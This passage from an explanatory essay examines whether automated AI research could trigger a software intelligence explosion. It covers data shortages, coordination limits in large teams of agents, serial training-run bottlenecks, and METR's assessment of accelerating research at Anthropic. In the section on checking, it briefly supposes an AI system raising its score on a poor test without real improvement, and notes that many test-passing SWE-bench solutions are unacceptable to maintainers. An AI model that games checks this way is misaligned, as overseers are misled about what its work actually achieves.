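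4. AI systems can learn to use techniques that people have never written about. Current models understand the transformer from millions of posts and programs. A new design would come with only a few AI-written papers, and today's models learn from about 100,000 to a million times more text than a person ever reads. They might therefore do worse research with the new design than with the old one. Davidson calls this cost a "paradigm tax", which a company could pay by generating many varied examples or by finding methods that learn from fewer.

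5. These difficulties slow every stage by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. For example, if two stages would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and a month and a half.

Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before it, because fully automating AI research may require data on skills such as research judgement, which are rarely recorded.

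The fifth premise is the most doubtful. If returns to research, r, are 2 in the growth model, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before, so data problems would have to get more than 41% worse with every doubling to stop the acceleration. But if r is 1.2, Forethought's central estimate, each doubling takes 89% as long, and data problems that got 12% worse each time would be enough to stop it.

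A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a related objection to the fourth premise. Good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so AI systems may need to learn from as few examples as people do before progress can accelerate at all. Davidson expects them to learn that efficiently only late in the explosion.

### How much past progress came from data

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate past gains in algorithmic efficiency. If many of those gains came from better human-made data, automated research might not be able to repeat them during a takeoff. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for a large fraction of the gains, and that only a few changes to algorithms have had a massive effect.

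*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, tests this with small models. The experimenters took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models using combinations of them, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

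The exact split between data and recipe is uncertain because these gains multiply to about 44-fold, but the newest data and recipe together gave only about 15-fold. The largest runs used only 10^19 calculations, and better filtering may help large models less. Most of the datasets were selected from the same web archive, and developers can improve a fixed archive only so much.

Taken at face value, the separate figures mean that data supplied about two-thirds of the progress, measured in logarithms. If the same share held for the research behind the central estimates of r (1.2 to 1.9), a complete stop in data improvements would lower those estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6. If data kept improving at half its past speed, they would fall to between 0.8 and 1.3, a range that includes the threshold for acceleration.

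This calculation is rough, but it conflicts with Davidson's view that data becoming harder to improve would cause only a one-time slowdown. He accepts that if progress would be half as fast without larger training runs, r would be half as high. The same reasoning seems to apply to gains that depended on human-made data. But Davidson also considers the possibility that data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approached the best human work. Past growth rates would then already reflect that difficulty, and progress could accelerate more than expected once AI systems had passed that level.

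Ryan Greenblatt adds that automated researchers could speed up this kind of work by training models on different datasets and seeing which does best. That would help them make better use of existing text, but it does not show that they could write better text.

### Where checking is slow

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems need practice to become good at most tasks, and that the data for this practice often doesn't exist. The internet has plenty of advice on raising money for a company but almost no complete records of people doing it. Learning more from each example cannot help if there are no examples. Simulations cannot help either, because their designers would have to know in advance how customers, voters or rivals would react.

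Reed also doubts that automated researchers could tell whether they were improving. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. A system that trained itself against a poor test of management could raise its score without getting better at management.

Davidson replies that inside a data centre, AI systems would need only a learning method that worked on many different digital tasks, rather than mastery of every job. Such methods often transfer well. AlphaZero, for example, used the same method to master chess and Go. After the explosion, 1,000 people in each occupation could record their work for four months, giving AI systems about 300 years of experience to learn from for each occupation.

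The AlphaZero example supports only part of this reply. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed. A better learning method would reduce the number of clinical trials or business decisions an AI system had to learn from, but somebody would still have to wait for the results. Companies may also refuse to share recordings that would help their competitors. Davidson thinks exclusive deals could solve this, and guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

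### Narrow and broad abilities

Reed mainly disputes that AI systems would become superintelligent at everything. AI research could keep accelerating even if they didn't. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research.

AI research therefore accelerates under the same condition as before, with narrow ability in place of general capability. Broad abilities accelerate only if they also keep benefiting from better algorithms. Suppose the feedback terms for AI research add up to 1.1, but each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the percentage effect of further gains on broad abilities by 0.3%. The total for broad abilities is then 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, so AI research speeds up while progress in broad abilities slows down.

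Differences in how quickly fields produce training data could cause this split. Every quick test in AI research gives an AI system a new example to learn from, while biology and management produce such examples slowly. A shortage of biological data could therefore delay new medicines without slowing the research that makes AI systems better at programming. Cunningham and colleagues call the clean split a strong simplification, since progress on tasks that are easy to check may eventually spread to other tasks.

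AI research also includes tasks that are hard to check. Transformer reports that Reed expects data shortages to slow AI research too, because it depends on skills such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of projects.

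## Dividing work among many AI researchers, and the time that steps take

Coordination gets harder as a workforce grows. Even if automated researchers all work on the scarcest input, a million of them may not ease the shortage much sooner than a thousand would, because they may repeat each other's work or have to wait for a step that extra researchers cannot shorten.

### Duplicated effort

Suppose there are 100 promising ways to make experiments cheaper, and each researcher picks one at random without telling the others. Ten researchers would try about 10 different ideas, a hundred would try about 63, and a thousand would try all 100, most of them several times. Researchers with similar tastes would duplicate even more work. If nine in ten picks fell on the same ten ideas, a hundred researchers would try fewer than 20.

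Copies of one AI model are likely to favor similar ideas. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that language models' ideas cluster in narrow areas, and warns that adding agents may not widen the range.

Standard growth models account for duplicated work through λ, which sets how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, but they put no limit on that speed. Every doubling of the workforce brings the same percentage gain. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues project a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half using a λ of 1.4, which they averaged from historical estimates. At that value, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few per cent a year, so the models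 may fail for extremely large workforces.

### When coordination is scarcer than researchers

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, calls it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the limit depends on the technology they have.

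Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", which covers anything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, this technology or the research inputs, determines how much effective research gets done. If a company has a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, it gets the output of 10,000.

If the limit on how many researchers can be useful rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard models hold. If the limit rises more slowly, but still fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, there is a slower explosion. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

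The earlier growth equation roughly models these cases. Suppose r is 1.5, λ is 1, and the workforce starts at the ceiling. Each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency provides 1% more AI researchers and raises the ceiling by p%.

| p | Result | Growth rate after a thousandfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Explosion, as in the standard model | 10 times the starting rate |
| 0.8 | Slower explosion | 2.5 times |
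| 0.67 | Steady exponential growth | The same |
| 0.5 | Progress slows down | About a third |

In this version, progress keeps accelerating only if p exceeds 1/r. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which puts the threshold between 0.83 and 0.53. Nobody has measured p, so an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion.

The effect of the ceiling also depends on how large the AI workforce is at the start. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. If this raises the ceiling to 100 times the initial AI workforce, then even with p at 0.5, the workforce would not reach it until efficiency had improved 10,000-fold, and much of a takeoff could happen before then. But the AI workforce may start out equivalent to millions of people, so it could also be at the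 ceiling from the first day.

### Results from teams of AI agents

Recent experiments have begun to show how results change with the number of agents. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. The agents had no manager, so they chose their own tasks, posted their findings and merged their code. The table shows the share of tests that the finished programs passed, on average and for pandoc, a document converter.

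| Agents | Average for five programs | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

On pandoc, going from one agent to 128 added 17 percentage points, and going from 128 to 1,024 added only four more. Larger teams also made progress sooner. Eight agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check, and 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents needed roughly a third of the time, but this comparison is crude because the checks were half an hour apart.

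In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, ranging from writing kernels to proving theorems, and kept the best result. When the agents worked independently, 50 of them achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. This is partly statistical. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 attempts averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9.

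Agents did better when they shared their findings, but only up to a certain team size. On each of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Across all 12 tasks, they beat 100 independent agents by an average of 27%. The largest gain was on a hard mathematical proof, where the best independent agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

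The two experiments used different models and ways of organising agents, but the tasks probably explain some of the difference in results. Agents can write separate parts of a large program, while a single kernel is harder to divide. The scores also have maximums, so a score that stops rising does not always mean that the extra agents were useless.

The most dramatic use of many agents so far is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Smithsonian Magazine's *It Ignited a Controversy Over Who Gets Credit* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which would take one agent about a century. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another, and that OpenAI did not try a run with a single agent. The result shows that people and AI systems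 can put a very large group of agents to work on one problem, but not how few agents would have been enough.

Coordination also uses compute. In the agent organisations that *Avalon-M1* studied, communication grew faster than the number of agents, while their code output grew more slowly. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tested older models, found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents. At that rate, a team ten times as large would use a hundred times as many tokens, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not sustain for long.

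### Research on coordination

AI researchers could work on easing the coordination limit, as they would with any other scarce input. Some improvements are simple, such as splitting 100 agents into ten teams, which required no better model. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents that shared their experience and took specialised roles wrote kernels with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than those written by agents exploring independently.

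In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that it also helped to periodically erase everything except the best solution so far and let the team start again from there. Agents that worked on a problem for a long time had made smaller and smaller changes, apparently because their past attempts held them back. On a programming contest problem, a stalled team that carried on as before improved its score by 1.4%, while one that started afresh improved by 9.2% at about 60% of the cost.

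One of the four tasks was small-scale AI research, in which agents tried to improve a program that trains a language model in five minutes. Four independent agents did no better on this task than one agent with the same total budget, although they did 10% to 21% better on the other three. A team that communicated and periodically started afresh did improve the language model by about 2% on average.

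These gains support the idea that research can raise the ceiling, but they do not show that it can keep doing so. As Trammell points out, research on coordination faces the same limits as other research. Coordination methods may also take a lot of compute to test, because a method that works for ten agents may fail for 10,000, and the direct way to find out is to run 10,000 agents.

A company could instead get more from each AI researcher. Trammell notes that AI researchers may become more intelligent, and that developers could eventually train them to think more differently from one another than people do. At present, copies of a model tend to share biases, so a hundred copies of Einstein might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein working with Bohr. Avalon-M1 also finds that coordination adds less as individual agents get stronger, so team size would matter less.

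Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Zhan et al. and Wang et al. have already varied the number of agents while holding time fixed, but mostly on problems outside AI research. To estimate p, researchers would also have to repeat the test with successive generations of models and compare the rise in the ceiling with the gain in efficiency.

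### Steps that have to wait

Even with perfect coordination, some steps would take a long time. A training run adjusts a model's parameters in many rounds, and each round starts from the result of the last. More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but Trammell argues that shortening each experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips. A company couldn't avoid the rounds by trying every possible result at once, because a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store.

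Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months on a training run. Adding more AI researchers can speed up the research but not the run.

| Speed of research | Total time with a 3-month run | Overall speed-up | Total time with a 1-month run | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 1 | 10 months | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 3.9 months | 3.1 | 1.9 months | 6.3 |
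| 100 times | 3.1 months | 3.9 | 1.1 months | 11 |
| Unlimited | 3 months | 4 | 1 month | 12 |

The run takes up a quarter of the original time, so unless it is shortened, the overall speed-up can't exceed four times. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. Once the rest of the research is ten times faster, the run takes up more than three-quarters of the remaining time, and shortening it helps far more than adding researchers.

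Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect better algorithms to make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. But a company that also uses these efficiency gains to train more capable models, as in near-frontier experiments, can't shorten its runs as much. With a fourfold gain, for example, it could halve the length of a run and still double the effective compute.

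Another option is to keep improving an existing model. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours post-training a small Qwen model that had only been pretrained. For about $12,000, they raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's finished version. So AI agents can do useful training research in days, but these agents mostly combined known methods to reach a level that people had already reached. The clearest limit on their work was how little their ideas varied.

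Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a long project can be split into several short ones. On a machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that two cooperating agents did better in six hours than one agent did in twelve. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with two or four shorter, independent runs on tasks such as speeding up AI software, using the same total chip time. The long run did better in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. The short runs were at a disadvantage because they could not share what they learned, but large systems may also need more steps that build on earlier ones.

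If many research steps must be done in order, faster thinking would help more than extra researchers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that new designs and training methods come from insights that build on one another, so adding agents does not speed them up. An AI system that thought a hundred times faster than a person could fit a year of such work into a few days, though it would still have to wait for its experiments.

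In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord defines the "generation time" as the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. It might be seconds for a change to an agent's harness, months for a new pretraining method and decades for a new way of printing chips. Ord proves that progress cannot reach infinity in finite time if the generation time has a minimum, however much each cycle adds. The fastest cycles do not avoid this limit, because each improves only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains if the rest stayed the same.

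A minimum generation time does not rule out a software intelligence explosion. If successive three-month cycles multiplied the efficiency of AI systems by 2, then 4, then 8, progress would still be accelerating. But Ord finds it plausible that each cycle would bring roughly the same percentage gain. In that case, progress would accelerate while automation shortened the cycles, settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate than today's, and eventually level off. Ord suggests that governments could track how far the cycles have shortened by requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

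## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

The leading AI companies have automated only part of their research, but that is enough to start testing whether compute holds the research back. If experiment compute were already a tight limit, AI help with coding and planning would barely speed up progress. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026).

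### Twice the earlier pace

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

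The public part of the evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of several analyses.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
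| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty varies. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

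METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is. But results from the newest unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

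METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### What METR found about bottlenecks

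METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the details, along with METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the forecasts. METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld the information because publishing it could help other developers go faster.

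Redaction can leave out important information, as an earlier case shows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

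Interviews give some idea of which inputs are now scarce. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding an idea used to take a day or two, so colleagues skipped some experiments, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a later critique, quotes another researcher as saying they are short of ideas and compute but no longer of code. If the quotation is accurate, the bottleneck has already shifted for at least one researcher.

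This is compatible with METR's finding, because Anthropic's supply of compute is growing quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company that can keep buying chips may see no bottleneck ahead, even if its researchers would achieve little without the new chips. METR's finding therefore doesn't show what would happen in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed.

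### How much faster the researchers would have to work

AI speeds up the work of researchers more than it speeds up progress, because researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for this is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ is 1 by assumption. Doubling the pace of software progress with the same compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)).

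Labour here means the speed at which people work, rather than their number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI provides a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if a company would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to lose them and have every technical employee work four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would help less, because they would have to divide up the work.

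Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies similar reasoning to METR's result. Model capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, and growth in training compute has not sped up. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

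| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed, with equal weights | Labour needed, with Greenblatt's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times |

The table assumes that research compute stays on its earlier trend. Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, researchers need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

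In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can easily misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

The amount of code that Anthropic produces suggests a smaller effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If coding used to be half of a researcher's job and AI sped up nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. But AI systems tend to write longer code than people do, and some of it is barely useful. If only half of today's code is worth counting, the speed-up falls to 2 times. Help with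 other tasks, such as planning experiments, would raise the speed-up.

With research compute on its earlier trend, a 2.8-fold speed-up in labour would make algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is less than the 2.5 to 3 times that METR's main result seems to require. Under Greenblatt's formula, research compute two to three times above its earlier trend would be enough to reach that range.

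### Whether extra research compute did part of the work

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that Anthropic probably added research compute, though his two-part condition for an explosion leaves out experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well.

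Suppose AI doubles the speed of research labour. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast, and an extra chip adds 1.46 times as much progress as before. The company therefore gains by adding chips until its research compute has also doubled. At that point, progress is twice as fast as it was originally, and an extra chip adds only as much progress as it did before the speedup.

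Doubling only labour would have raised the pace to 1.46 times the original, and doubling only compute would have raised it to 1.37 times. Because these factors multiply to 2, Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to their exponents, with 55% for AI's effect on labour and 45% for compute. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and applying Tadepalli's split to that share gives 44% for AI itself and 36% for compute, with the other 20% due to something else.

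The split depends on the weights. If labour's weight were instead a third, in line with salaries' share of development costs, AI would account for only 27% of the whole acceleration.

The calculation also assumes that each extra chip costs the company the same, but Anthropic may have to take chips from its customers or from training runs, and the loss per chip grows as it takes more. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share could reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. Greenblatt's formula gives nearly the same answer, about 2.4 times, if 80% means AI's share of what labour and compute achieved together.

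METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Anthropic would have had less reason to add the compute without AI, so one could credit AI with the full effect of both. But AI would have achieved much less without the compute, so one could also credit AI with only part of that effect. The first approach is suitable for asking what caused the acceleration, and the second for asking what would happen if compute stopped growing.

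Tadepalli infers the growth in Anthropic's research compute mainly from the company's incentives. No public figures show whether this growth exceeded the earlier trend. You's estimate covers all of Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, and steady fourfold growth would not by itself be an acceleration.

A December statement by Anthropic makes Tadepalli's account more plausible. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated their training compute. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

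A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, a training run of 10^26 calculations costs about $140 million. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A company can therefore make most of its progress through better algorithms while using far more compute to find those algorithms than to train the models it releases. (Serving customers also takes up much of the spending, and the exact split is not public.)

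### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough yet

A doubling of the pace does not show that progress could keep accelerating by itself, because Anthropic's staff and compute both grew during the period METR studied. The test for self-sustaining acceleration holds such outside inputs fixed.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated returns to research, r, in two ways. They first measured research input by the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields, but the margins of error were wide.

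They then used OpenAI's staff and spending since late 2022, which allowed them to count compute as an input.

| Quantity | Yearly growth | In natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, estimated from total compute spending | 3.7-fold | 1.3 |
| Staff | 2.3-fold | 0.85 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 1.1 |

Compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so its weight is 0.67. Research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by that rate gives an r of about 0.96.

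If the stock of chips is fixed and better software does not allow more experiments, only the labour part of research input can grow. If labour has a weight of a third, doubling it raises research input by just 26%, which is a third of a doubling on a log scale. Ho and Whitfill therefore cut all their estimates of r to about a third of their original values. Their estimate of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and Chan and colleagues' central range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6. With Greenblatt's weights, that range would become 0.7 to 1.05, with its top still just above the threshold.

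The cut is too large if better software also makes experiments cheaper, and too small if labour and compute are complements.

The estimates before the cut are also uncertain. A count of language-model papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came largely from work on computer vision. Figures for one company miss outside research too. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume it was constant. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could change by close to a factor of ten if some of the assumptions behind them were relaxed.

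Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. Each point would have to add at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, and 15% to about 4 times.

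They conclude that AI research has probably not reached self-sustaining acceleration, but that the effect of each point has been growing and could pass the threshold soon. Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment. If Cotra is right that researchers now work about ten times as fast with AI, 9% may already be too low. If Tadepalli is right that a good part of the recent speed-up came from compute, METR's result is weaker evidence that the feedback loop has strengthened.

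### How forecasters read the evidence

Cotra calls METR's assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. As models improve, they should speed up researchers more, which should lead to still better models. A simple extrapolation of this compounding gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the assessment much the same way but changed few expectations, because AI companies had already been describing an acceleration. Others had expected less; Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

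In November, Dwarkesh Patel also came to see a fast takeoff as more likely. He writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI progress in mathematics. That progress is weaker evidence about whether automated AI research could overcome a compute bottleneck, since checking a proof doesn't require a large training run.

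The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer timeline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

People can accept METR's figures and still disagree about the next few years. Greenblatt's formula implies that, with research compute on its earlier trend, doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, quadrupling it takes 12 times as much, and raising it tenfold takes 66 times as much. These multiples leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. People who expect AI to make researchers hundreds of times faster can still forecast an explosion. Those who expect AI's help to level off, or expect labour and compute to be stronger complements than the formula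 assumes, will forecast a much smaller speed-up.

### Limits on research compute

Tadepalli concludes that the evidence supports rules that restrict research compute. If a company has to add compute to benefit fully from its AI researchers, a cap would slow it down even if those researchers kept improving.

The next table shows the estimated effect for a company whose labour has become ten times as productive. It uses Greenblatt's weights and three values of σ.

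| Research compute, relative to its earlier trend | Pace if σ = 0.5 | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No increase | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 times | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Capping research compute at its earlier trend would cut the pace by about half if labour and compute are substitutes, and by four-fifths if they are strong complements. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, fall on both sides of 1, so they do not show which of the three columns is closest to the truth, but the cap has a large effect in all of them.

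A cap on chips would be weaker over time than the table suggests, because the company would have a strong reason to use less compute for each experiment. It would also be hard to enforce. The same chips can run experiments, train models and serve customers, so regulators would need to know what each job was for. A rule that covered only large training runs would not limit most research compute.

The division of credit between AI and compute also affects Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra describes as capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI automation rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company has said it may do so imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated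 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company could dispute such a finding by attributing the speedup to compute it added in response to AI, so the policy would work better if it specified how to count that compute.

### Data and experiments that could settle it

Companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them above all for three things: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company; how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and inference; and how much AI contributes directly, measured for example by the share of technical advances it produces. Spending figures from before and after late 2025 would show whether research compute rose as Tadepalli expects. The share of advances produced by AI would be a better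 measure of its contribution than lines of code or staff polls.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company allocates its compute. The paper includes a first set of figures for Anthropic, and Anthropic promises to give outside evaluators access to check them. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned METR check before METR had reached a conclusion. The check was meant to examine how Anthropic divided compute between safety and capabilities.

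Because spending data alone cannot show what would have happened with less compute, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. One would simplify Cunningham and colleagues' randomised trial by varying only the compute each research team gets. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, compute would be a weak bottleneck.

Another experiment would test improvements found in small training runs in larger ones, to show how often a company needs near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill also want controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better data, like the comparison of training recipes and datasets on Patel's site but at larger scale. They also suggest cheaper historical studies, such as checking whether most advances come from the companies with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

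The experiments on scale are the hardest for outsiders to do. Testing whether a method works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Only a few companies have that much, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.
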